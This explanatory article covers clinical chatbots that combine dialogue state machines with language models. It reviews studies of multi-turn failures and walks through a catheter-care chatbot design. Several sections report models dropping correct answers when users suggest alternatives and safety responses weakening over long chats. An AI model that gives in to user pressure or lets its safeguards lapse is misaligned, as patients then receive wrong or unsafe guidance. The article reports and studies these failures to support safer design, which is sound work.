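# Combining dialogue state machines with language models in clinical conversations

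## Scripts, dialogue states and language models

A clinical conversational agent is a program that talks with patients, by text or voice, to do part of a clinician's work, such as taking a history, advising on a symptom or leading a therapy exercise. For decades most of these programs were scripted (or rule-based) chatbots, in which people wrote every sentence and every path through the conversation in advance. The newer alternative is open generation, in which a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, writes each reply and chooses the direction of the conversation, guided only by a general instruction. In a hybrid system, a script or a state machine controls the order of the steps, and a language model does some of the interpreting or writing.

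In *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for cancer patients who live at home with a catheter in a vein. Their plan requires the chatbot to respond to a reported fever by asking for the current temperature, comparing it with 38°C, and telling the patient to seek immediate medical attention if the reading is higher.

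Suppose the patient types "I've been hot and shivery since this morning." A scripted chatbot searches the message for words on its list. The search may fail because the message does not contain "fever", in which case the patient gets a menu or an apology. Once the patient picks "fever" from the menu, the chatbot follows the nurses' plan, using the same question, threshold and referral for every patient. If it expects a bare number, it may still fail to interpret an answer such as "38 and a half, I think".

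Under open generation, a strong current model would very probably recognise a possible fever from the patient's wording and ask for a temperature reading. But nothing outside the model makes it ask. It might start with the common causes of chills, or suggest fluids and rest, and ask for the temperature later or never.

In a hybrid system, the language model labels the patient's message as a report of fever, and the surrounding program moves to the step "ask for temperature". The model words the question. If the patient answers "38 and a half, I think", the model converts this to 38.5, and ordinary code compares that number with 38. The program then moves to the referral, which the patient receives either as fixed text or in the model's phrasing.

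### The state machine

A state machine is a finite set of steps with fixed rules for which step may follow which. Each step, called a "state" in the formal literature, is one position in the conversation plan, such as "ask for temperature". A complete definition lists the set of steps Q, the possible inputs, a transition rule δ that takes the current step and an input and returns the next step, a starting step q₀, and a set F of steps at which the conversation may end. A chatbot also needs an output rule λ for choosing the message to send. *CLARITY* (2025), which describes a clinical triage system, uses this form, with δ: Q × W → Q and λ: Q × W → Ω, where W contains the possible user messages together with the earlier chat, and Ω contains the possible replies.

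A transition condition is a test that must be true before the conversation moves from one step to another. The whole state machine for the fever exchange fits in a few rows.

| Current step | Transition condition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Patient reports a fever | Ask for temperature |
| Ask for temperature | Reading above 38°C | Send to urgent care |
| Ask for temperature | Reading of 38°C or lower | Give advice on monitoring |
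| Ask for temperature | No usable reading | Ask for temperature |
| Send to urgent care | Message sent | End |
| Give advice on monitoring | Message sent | End |

The question, the threshold and the referral come from Lee and colleagues; the other rows are one plausible way to complete the plan. The design's safety comes from having no rule that leads directly from the start to advice, so every patient must go through the temperature question first. This guarantees only the order of the steps. If the program reads "38.6" as "36.8", the machine will follow its rules and still give the wrong advice.

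The table also has gaps. A patient who never gives a reading would stay in the fourth row forever, so designers cap the number of attempts, as the definition in *CLARITY* does. The question "can I shower with this thing in?" matches no row, so the system needs a fallback, a set response for messages that fit no scripted path. A patient who reports chest pain halfway through the fever questions needs escalation, which means the system must leave the planned conversation and send the patient to urgent help or to a human.

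### The record and the cycle of a turn

A bare state machine stores only its current step. To store ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, it would need 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions of each step, one for each combination of answers. Designers avoid this by keeping the facts the patient has given so far in a separate record, as named fields outside the running text (fever: yes; temperature: 38.5; shivering: yes). The current step and the record together make up the dialogue state.

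The idea is much older than language models. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces it to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program. GUS held a "frame" of empty "slots" for facts such as the destination and date, and asked questions until it had filled them. A program like this can choose its next question by checking which slots are empty.

Once there is a record, each turn of the conversation follows the same cycle. Let uₜ be the patient's message at turn t, rₜ the record, qₜ the step and yₜ the reply.

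1. Update the record: rₜ = U(rₜ₋₁, qₜ₋₁, uₜ)
2. Choose the next step: qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, rₜ)
3. Generate the reply: yₜ ~ P(y | qₜ, rₜ)

The update rule U needs the previous step as well as the message, because "yes" can't be interpreted without the question before it. The sign ~ means that the system draws the reply from a set of possible replies, whose probabilities depend on the step and the record. In practice the model usually receives the last few messages too. Jurafsky and Martin call the components that do these three jobs the dialogue-state tracker, the dialogue policy and sentence realization.

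In the fever exchange, the first message sets "fever" to yes and leaves "temperature" empty, so δ returns "ask for temperature". The second message fills in 38.5, and δ returns "send to urgent care". If the patient had opened with "I have a fever of 38.5", one update would have filled both fields, and a rule that skips questions with known answers could have returned "send to urgent care" immediately. Because the message affects the choice of step only through the record, a symptom cannot change the route if the update misses it or the record has no field for it.

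Either code or a language model can carry out each part of the cycle, and designs differ mainly in how they divide the work. The counselling system in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) has a language model rewrite the dialogue state after every client message, using the old version and the last six utterances. The model sometimes dropped entries or added duplicates, so code compares the new version with the old and merges in only the differences. *SHERPA* (2025), a general framework with no clinical content, can choose the next step using either fixed rules or a language model that picks from the available transitions. The therapy chatbot in *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026), which runs on GPT-4o, falls between these two options. It has 12 steps in four phases (initiation, exploration,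 intervention and conclusion), and a model judge, a separate language-model call that answers a question about the conversation, assesses whether the user has said enough for the current step to end.

All of this assumes that the system knows which step the conversation is at. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation*. A patient who says "It gets worse at night" could mean the fever or a pain in the arm, so their system estimates a probability for every possible state s given the history hₜ, written bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ), and revises the estimates at each turn. It then bases both its next action and its reply on the most probable state alone, so from there it works much like a state machine.

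### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a hybrid system, its prompt may contain a standing instruction, the current step, the record and the recent messages. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates these probabilities with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

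Always taking the most probable token makes text dull and repetitive, so most systems sample each token at random in proportion to its probability. "All" is the most likely choice here, but another word will follow more than half the time. This is the main reason the same message can get different replies. Early differences also grow, because the model conditions each new token on the ones it has already produced. For example, a reply that happens to begin with "Rest and fluids" will probably continue on that subject.

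A setting called temperature controls how widely the probabilities are spread across tokens. The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores u into probabilities with a function called softmax. With a temperature τ, the formula becomes softmax(u/τ). At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95. As τ approaches zero, the system nearly always picks the most probable token.

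Even at a temperature of zero, commercial services do not always give the same reply to the same prompt. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the problem to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change the next token. Engineers can remove this source of variation and make the replies repeatable, but a model that skips the question about the patient's temperature would then skip it every time.

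### Why clinical conversations have an order

Variation matters little in small talk, but *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) describes clinical dialogue as a series of decisions toward a goal, made while much of the medical reality is missing from what the patient mentions. The system has to ask because patients often do not know which facts are important. For example, someone with a catheter and a chill may see no connection between them.

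It also has to ask at the right time. Red-flag questions, which look for signs of a dangerous cause, should come before any advice, since a patient who has been reassured may close the chat. A therapy exercise that revisits painful memories needs the person's consent before it starts. Lee and colleagues describe the accepted order of a consultation as identifying the problem, assessing the patient, and then giving information suited to them. They argue that the usual ways of improving a medical language model cannot enforce such an order. Fine-tuning, further training on examples from the field, only makes the right order more likely. Retrieval, which fetches passages from approved documents and places them in the prompt, supplies the right content but does not control the order. A guardrail, a check that can block, replace or redirect a message before it reaches the model or the patient,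 can stop a bad reply but does not by itself supply the question that should have come first. Researchers use the word fidelity for how completely and competently a conversation delivers the clinical protocol it is meant to follow.

A script keeps the conversation in order but has drawbacks. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (2025), a meta-analysis of chatbots for depression and anxiety, lists common complaints about scripted programs: they misread unusual or ambiguous messages, sound stiff and repeat themselves. Repetition does the most harm in programs that people are supposed to use for weeks. Writing more sentences helps, but it takes labour. In *Self-initiated humour protocol*, Edalat, Hu and colleagues (2025) paid people online to reword 122 basic replies, each belonging to one step of their chatbot's conversation, then checked every new version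 by hand for anything offensive or unsafe.

Rigidity is the harder problem, because real patients do not wait for the next question. Lu and colleagues examined five collections of real online consultations, four of them Chinese. On average, patients volunteered facts that nobody had asked for in about 32% of their turns and raised a new health concern in about 18%. In simulated online consultations, the figures were 15% and 8%. This gap is a concern for anyone who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients, which are language models that play a patient from a written case. The doctors in the real consultations took up about 61% of these unprompted contributions in their next message and let the rest pass, at least for the moment. Designers of a fixed script can build in that choice only for the interruptions they foresee.

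### From scripted health chatbots to language models

The first well-known program of this kind was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's sentences and turning them into questions. GUS followed in 1977, and by Jurafsky and Martin's account, its frame-based design dominated industry for more than 30 years. Health chatbots drew on both traditions. *Neural Conversational Agent for Weight Loss Counseling* (Kotov, Idalski Carcone and Towner, 2024) describes several. Bonobot, a stress-management counsellor built on ELIZA, used keywords to trigger prepared templates. Woebot, an app for cognitive behavioural therapy, offered users a set of possible answers at each point and replied with prepared phrases. Animated counsellors had voices and gestures, but patients also had to choose their answers from a list.

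Language models offered an alternative to scripted dialogue, but health developers were wary of them at first. In 2022 Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, in *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World*, judged models of the GPT-3 generation too unpredictable to counsel patients alone. They proposed an early hybrid in which a rule-based tracker picks the next step based on the steps already used and the facts still missing, and the system chooses between human-written and machine-written replies for each turn. The market has since moved much further toward generated replies. According to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026), the Woebot app closed in 2025, and its once rule-based rival Wysa now advertises "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework". Many people skip the specialised apps. In surveys collected in *A scoping review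 on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), between 24% and 48.7% of users had turned to language models for their mental health.

Abbas Edalat, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has worked on both scripted chatbots and ones that use language models. For the 2025 humour study, his team chose a fully scripted chatbot because language models could produce toxic or false statements. A year later, Edalat and other researchers used GPT-4o to word the responses of the 12-step therapy chatbot in *Structure Matters*. They also built two versions without a state machine so that users could compare the hybrid design with open generation on the same model. One version had the same therapy instructions in a single long prompt, and the other had no therapy content.

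## How language models lose track of long clinical conversations

A single long prompt can contain every step of a clinical protocol, as it did in one of the comparison chatbots from *Structure Matters*. The model then has to keep to that protocol over many messages, while the patient supplies facts in pieces and out of order. Designers add outside control mainly to prevent five failures:

- The model answers before it knows enough. A patient mentions chills, and the reply explains how to rest with flu, although the model has not yet learned that the patient has a catheter.
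- The model skips a compulsory question. A weekly depression check-in turns to poor sleep, and the session ends without the question about suicidal thoughts.
- The model forgets or contradicts an earlier answer. The patient reports 38.5°C in the third message, and a later reply begins "since you don't have a fever".
- The model follows the patient off the task. Halfway through a breathing exercise, the patient asks about a dispute with an insurer, and the exercise never resumes.
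- Safety behaviour weakens. Early in a chat, a remark about wanting to die brings the number of a crisis line. A hundred messages later, a similar remark brings only sympathy.

### The same task at once and in pieces

Most tests of language models supply all the facts in one message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when the facts arrive gradually. The study took 600 problems from existing tests, covering six kinds of task such as arithmetic, database queries and summaries, and split each into pieces called "shards". In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. None of the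 tasks was clinical, but a model faces much the same situation when a patient opens with "I feel awful" and gives the details later.

Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% when the facts of a problem came in pieces over a conversation. GPT-4.1 solved 91.7% of the arithmetic problems from a single message and 70.7% in conversation, and on database queries it dropped from 93.0% to 46.0%. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces of a problem into one message as a list. The models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring favoured the conversational version, because a model could attempt an answer at every turn and the researchers counted its best attempt.

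They ran each problem ten times in each condition to separate ability from luck. If S is the set of scores from those runs, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of S, and unreliability as the gap between good and bad runs:

U = percentile₉₀(S) − percentile₁₀(S)

Aptitude fell by only 16% in conversation, but unreliability, the gap between a model's good and bad runs, more than doubled to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. Most models could still do the task on a good run, but a clinic using one would have trouble predicting which patients would get a good run. Lowering the temperature barely helped. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's gap was 2.8 points when all the facts were in one message and about 30 points in conversation.

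This kind of failure depends more on starting with incomplete information than on the length of the conversation. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the drop in performance appeared as soon as the researchers split a problem across two messages, and splitting it further made little difference.

### Proposed causes

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the models' tendency to propose a full answer before they had the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions. Those assumptions stayed in the prompt, and later replies built on them. For example, a model that has already suggested flu may interpret "my arm is sore" as a muscle ache when the soreness is at the catheter site.

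One of their experiments supports this explanation. After a conversation that revealed the facts gradually, a final message restated them all. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same facts in a single message with no conversation before it. The earlier exchange lowered the score by about 14 points even though the final message contained every fact. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Leaving GPT-5-mini's earlier replies out of the prompt raised its accuracy by 25 points on arithmetic and 58 points on code. The test used problems that the model had often failed with the full history, which probably exaggerates the gain.

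Opening instructions may also lose influence as the prompt fills up. A 300-word protocol is most of the prompt at the start of a chat, but only about 3% of it after 10,000 words of conversation. This share is a poor measure of influence, because models give some tokens far more weight than others. Still, *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 by the software company Chroma, found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Laban and colleagues saw a somewhat different pattern, in which models relied too much on the first and last messages and neglected the middle, where most of a patient's answers are. Failing to keep to instructions and forgetting facts may be separate weaknesses, and the benchmark in *MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, treats keeping to instructions and remembering facts as separate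 skills.

Training may encourage models to answer hastily and to agree with users. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. A rater who sees only one exchange may well prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, and agreement over a correction. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, suspect that this is why models abandon sound positions when a user suggests something else. They compared finished models without varying their training, so their results can't confirm this.

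Other information is lost before the prompt reaches the model. Models accept a limited amount of text, so software may drop the oldest messages of a long chat or replace them with a summary. Instructions can also be lost this way, and no improvement in the model would fix that, because the model never receives them. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examines software libraries that pass conversations to models from different companies. When a prohibition given in mid-conversation was present, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused the forbidden request in all 30 trials. When the researchers removed the prohibition, it refused in none.

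A model that keeps rewriting a summary may also lose information from it. *LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (2026) describes a Microsoft Research test in which 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 20 successive edits to a document. The top models lost about a quarter of the content on average, mostly through rare but very large failures. A patient's record is shorter and more regular than most documents, so the figure may not apply to it. But a single large failure could delete an allergy from the record, which is a good reason to have code merge the changes, as the 2025 motivational interviewing system does.

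A language model may lose the whole conversation history between sessions. In their survey of mental-health applications, *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe most conversational systems as working within a single session. They place systems that remember a patient between sessions at the frontier of current research.

### Tests with medical conversations

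*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 1,035 diagnostic cases in pieces. In one condition, the model received the multiple-choice question first, was told to wait until it had enough information to answer, and could revise its answer later. In the other, the model received the question only with the last piece of the case. When the question came first, the models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns.

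The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 600 of the cases, which come from US medical licensing questions.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |

Med42, an older model with extra medical training, answered nearly every case before seeing any clinical information. The two newer models did so in only 4–6% of cases. They also recovered well from early mistakes. GPT-5-mini moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20% of these cases, and from right to wrong in 1.7%. On this task, it is no longer true that models which take a wrong turn "do not recover", as Laban and colleagues wrote in 2025.

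First answers still matter, though, for patients who leave early. A different problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was that it never settled on an answer in about 22% of these cases when the question came first. Its two middle figures in the table exclude those cases.

Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt a premature answer. Fang and colleagues moved the same results to different points in ten-turn cases. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75% of cases, despite instructions to wait. When they came at the halfway point, it did so in about 14%. A program outside the model can avoid this problem by not asking for an assessment until the record contains every required fact. This resembles the condition in which the question came last, where GPT-5-mini scored almost as well as when it received the whole case at once.

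Neither Fang's team nor Laban's tested the second failure on the list, in which the model skips a question. In both experiments, the model received the missing facts whether or not it asked for them, whereas a real patient often would not mention them unless asked.

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when the user keeps proposing alternatives, as a worried patient does by asking whether it could be flu, and then whether it could be the new tablets. They turned multiple-choice medical questions into a series of choices. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one, then was shown the other wrong answers one at a time, each with an invitation to switch. It was scored as correct only if it chose the right answer at every turn, so small error rates compound. A model that rejects each wrong answer 95% of the time would reject all three only 86% of the time (0.95³).

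Most of the 17 models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together. GPT-5.2 was barely affected. On the licensing questions, its accuracy went from 90.5% to 89.8%, while GPT-4o's fell from 85.5% to 80.0%.

The results were much worse when the researchers removed the right answer and the model had to stay with "none of the above". GPT-5.2 held that position to the end in 69.5% of the licensing questions and GPT-4o in 41.0%. On harder cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 did so in 49.0%. Guo and colleagues report these as falls of 21 points or more, but the baseline in their table repeats the accuracy scores from the version with the right answer present, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The final rates are still low enough to matter, because a triage chatbot often has to maintain that it can't tell yet when a patient wants a diagnosis.

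Patients' own questions are less tidy than exam cases. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 real threads from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. The models answered each patient's questions in order, and GPT-4o graded their replies from 0 to 100 against the physician's. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening questions to 59.0 by the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. After a wrong reply, GPT-5's next reply was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct one.

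Munnangi and Savage tested whether models' early mistakes make their later answers worse, and found little evidence that they do. They replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' own. If the mistakes had caused the decline, scores should have recovered, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, and GPT-5's score on the third question dropped further, from 59.0 to 50.0. Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder in themselves. Errors may also cluster because some threads are harder than others throughout.

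Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that removing a model's own replies helps. In Laban's problems, every message adds to one answer, and an early guess interferes with it. In a forum thread, each message may ask something new, and the model's earlier explanation can be useful background. GPT-5's replies averaged 386 words and the physicians' averaged 62, so the swap also removed a lot of material. A hybrid system that wipes the history at every step could lose useful background along with the bad guesses.

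There is less evidence on mental health. *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (Chandra, Sriraman et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, in 2,284 conversations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The models named the exact diagnosis in about 31% of cases. One measure of R1's diagnostic accuracy was 29.6% lower when the model had sent 10 to 15 messages than when it had sent 5 to 10, and a score for how well it conveyed the patient's own risk was 12.8% lower.

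These comparisons cannot show that length caused the decline, since harder cases may take longer. Outside structure alone also did not make the model good at diagnosis. The system already led the conversations through five stages, from building trust to responding to emotions, and moved on after five turns in any stage.

### Safety behaviour in long chats

OpenAI described the fifth failure in its own product in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as an exchange grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The post followed news of a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT at length.

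The few measurements from outside OpenAI also suggest that safety declines as a conversation gets longer. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, reports a median safety score of about 9.5 for the first reply, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Models with extra medical training fell below 4.0 by the third. The benchmark builds on research into deliberate misuse, so its results apply more to determined users than to a patient who gradually becomes more distressed. Its three-turn conversations are also much shorter than the ones OpenAI had in mind.

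In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that a retrained default model gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in conversations about mental health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of acceptable responses on suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%, and the company put reliability above 95% in longer, more difficult conversations. Aigazine's *OpenAI's GPT-5 October Update* describes a chart in which the August version of GPT-5's performance declined as chats lengthened, while the October version's stayed near 100%. If that is right, retraining removed most of the measured effect of length within two months. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which use its own definition of a good response.

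In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced updates for risk that emerges over time, which work partly outside the model's ordinary use of the chat history. They include "safety summaries", which carry forward relevant context. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that, with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Like the record in a hybrid system, a safety summary keeps an important fact from getting lost among hundreds of messages.

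### Whether better models will make outside control unnecessary

Laban and colleagues argue that models should handle long conversations without help. They tried a simple form of help, repeating all the facts so far in every user message, but GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below its score with the facts in one message. On this view, a state machine temporarily compensates for a weakness that developers can remove through training.

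Some of the 2026 evidence supports that view. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used further training to recover 75–100% of the loss on tasks like Laban's, and all but the smallest of its models kept their performance on single messages. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how well assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers as the state of the conversation changed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 74%. These results suggest that the most basic failures are shrinking, as do GPT-5.2's resistance to wrong suggestions and GPT-5-mini's ability to correct itself.

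The overall loss has shrunk more slowly. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated their experiment on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on factual questions that required several pieces of information. Their scores fell by 17% when each question came in parts, and retrieval raised the scores but didn't close the gap.

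Language models still benefited from outside help in November 2026. *Agentic Context Management* tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 with and without resetting the conversation history before they answered. The models did better with the reset in 33 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 15.9 points. This is a much larger gain than Laban's team got from repeating the facts, probably because a reset also removes the early guesses. None of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the remaining gap may be smaller than these results suggest.

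When a protocol has compulsory steps, a state machine can still be useful even if the model is very reliable. Suppose a protocol has ten required questions and the model asks each one 99% of the time. If the omissions are independent, nearly one conversation in ten will miss at least one question (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). A state machine that cannot move past an empty field prevents these omissions, provided it fills the fields correctly. As models improve, the benefit of adding a state machine depends more on whether the model skips questions more often than the surrounding program misreads answers.

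## A complete example: a chatbot for catheter care

The fever plan in Lee and colleagues' study is part of a larger chatbot from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul for cancer patients with a peripherally inserted central catheter. This thin tube enters a vein in the upper arm, ends in a large vein near the heart, and often stays in for months. Between hospital visits, patients or their relatives have to change the dressing, flush the tube with heparin (a drug that prevents clots) and watch for infection. The team built three versions of the chatbot on the same language model, and only one version has state machines.

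The hospital had already tried a fully scripted catheter chatbot. *User Experiences of a Chatbot* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 56 patients and caregivers who were offered it in late 2022 used it. Most inquiries came through buttons, but the logs of 25 users also contain 100 typed messages. The chatbot failed to recognise 31 of these because they gave too little context (for example, just "heparin" or "injection"), and it could not ask what the person meant. One caregiver who asked about disinfection remembered the reply as "I can't answer that. Please go back to the beginning."

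### Thirty small machines

For the new chatbot, two oncology nurses wrote consultation plans as trees of yes-or-no questions. The team turned these into 30 small state machines, each for one kind of problem. Lee and colleagues count 130 steps and 72 conditional transitions, the points where a patient's answer determines the next step.

| Subject | Machines | Steps in each | Conditional transitions in each |
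|---|---|---|---|
| Problems at the insertion site | 4 | 4–7 | 2–4 |
| Torn or dislodged catheter | 2 | 3–5 | 0 |
| Arm swelling; fever after a heparin flush | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Scheduling of care | 3 | 2–4 | 0–2 |
| Heparin | 4 | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| Equipment and changing hospitals | 3 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| How long the catheter can stay in | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Daily activities | 9 | 2–4 | 0–2 |
| Blood tests and blood pressure | 2 | 2 | 0 |

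The rows do not add up to the published totals of 130 steps and 72 conditional transitions. Even the highest figure in every range gives only 116 and 54, so the published totals may be miscounts. Either way, the machines are very short. The two for a torn or dislodged catheter contain no questions and give their instructions in a fixed order, which suits someone who has to act immediately.

Nurses can check a four-step machine quickly. But with 30 such machines, it is important to choose the right one at the start, because a patient who enters the wrong one gets a script that is correct for a different problem.

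### One message through the system

Suppose a patient types "I flushed the line an hour ago and now I'm hot and shivery." The program sends this to the language model with an instruction to classify it. The model returns a few lines of JSON, a text format that ordinary code can read, with the identifier of the best-matching machine and a confidence score. If k is the machine and c is the score, the program applies this rule:

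- c ≥ 0.8: start machine k
- c < 0.8: use retrieval

Suppose the model returns the state machine for fever after a heparin flush, with a score of 0.9. The program starts that machine and takes the message stored at its first step. A separate model call then rewrites the clinical text in plain, conversational language. The patient reads a paraphrase of what the nurses approved, and Lee and colleagues do not describe any check that the paraphrase preserves thresholds and instructions.

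When the patient answers, the program looks for keywords that mean yes or no. If the answer is more complicated, a model judge at temperature zero labels it yes, no or unclear. A yes or a no triggers the matching transition, and the cycle repeats until the machine reaches its final state.

Lee and colleagues describe only yes-or-no branches. If the question is whether the temperature is above 38°C and the patient types "38 and a half, I think", the judge has to classify that answer as a yes or a no. In a system with a record, code would compare the temperature with 38°C.

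Retrieval is the fallback. The team split the hospital's patient-education documents into paragraphs and used a second model to turn each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program does the same with the patient's message and compares the two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the two texts should be in meaning. The program puts the three closest paragraphs into the prompt, along with up to five earlier exchanges, and the model writes an answer from them. This answer also goes through the rewriting call.

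These calls take time, and an opening message needs at least two, one for classifying and one for rewriting. An unclear answer needs three. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) measured a median delay of 0.98 seconds for a classification call to Claude Haiku 4.5. At that speed, three calls in a row would keep the patient waiting about three seconds. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to measure their system's delay, its cost, and how often it falls back to retrieval.

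### What a confidence score of 0.8 means

The confidence score looks like a probability, but the model writes it in the same way as any other text. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the messages that receive 0.8 really do go to the right machine. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts n answers into groups B₁ to B_M by their stated confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

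ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 classifications and gets 80 of them right, the gap for that group is 0.10.

The catheter chatbot runs on GPT-4o-mini, whose confidence ratings were unreliable in another study. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had the model answer simulated patients' questions about their scan reports and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. It rated its confidence 9 in 84% of cases. Of its 113 most serious errors, 106 came with a rating of 8 or higher. Of all answers rated 8 or higher, 16.1% were inadequate, the same share as among its answers overall. A cut-off at 8 would have removed almost none of the bad answers. Explaining a scan report is harder than choosing among 30 machines, and Shin and colleagues used the model without fine-tuning, so the ratings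 may work better in the catheter chatbot, but Lee and colleagues don't report testing the threshold.

Newer models are better at this. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o had the largest calibration error, at 0.127, compared with 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-mini had an error of 0.091, which is relevant to designers who choose a small model to save money.

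Fine-tuning can also shift confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared scores before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, task and type of score. They became a worse guide to quality in 112 combinations and a better one in 104. The scores came from token probabilities or from the agreement between repeated answers, so the result applies only indirectly to a score that the model writes itself. Still, it is a good reason to test a threshold on the fine-tuned model that will use it.

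Even with perfect calibration, the right threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that the suggested machine is the right one, W the harm of starting a wrong machine, and R the harm of using retrieval when the suggested machine was right. Starting the machine is the better choice when

(1 − p) × W < p × R, which means p > W / (W + R)

A threshold of 0.8 is therefore correct if a wrong script does four times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback. The ratio probably differs between machines. For a question about showering, either mistake is minor. For a possible infection, missing the script could be the worse error, so a lower threshold would make sense. Boie and colleagues also conclude that no single threshold suits every use.

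A designer can avoid the numerical score by giving the model an explicit label for messages that fit none of the options. Rodrigues and Vas tested this on a public dataset of everyday requests in 150 categories, plus 1,000 messages that fit none of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% of the unrelated messages. RoBERTa, an older and much faster kind of model they had trained on labelled examples, caught 58.1%. Even with Claude Haiku 4.5, about one in seven unrelated messages would have started a script.

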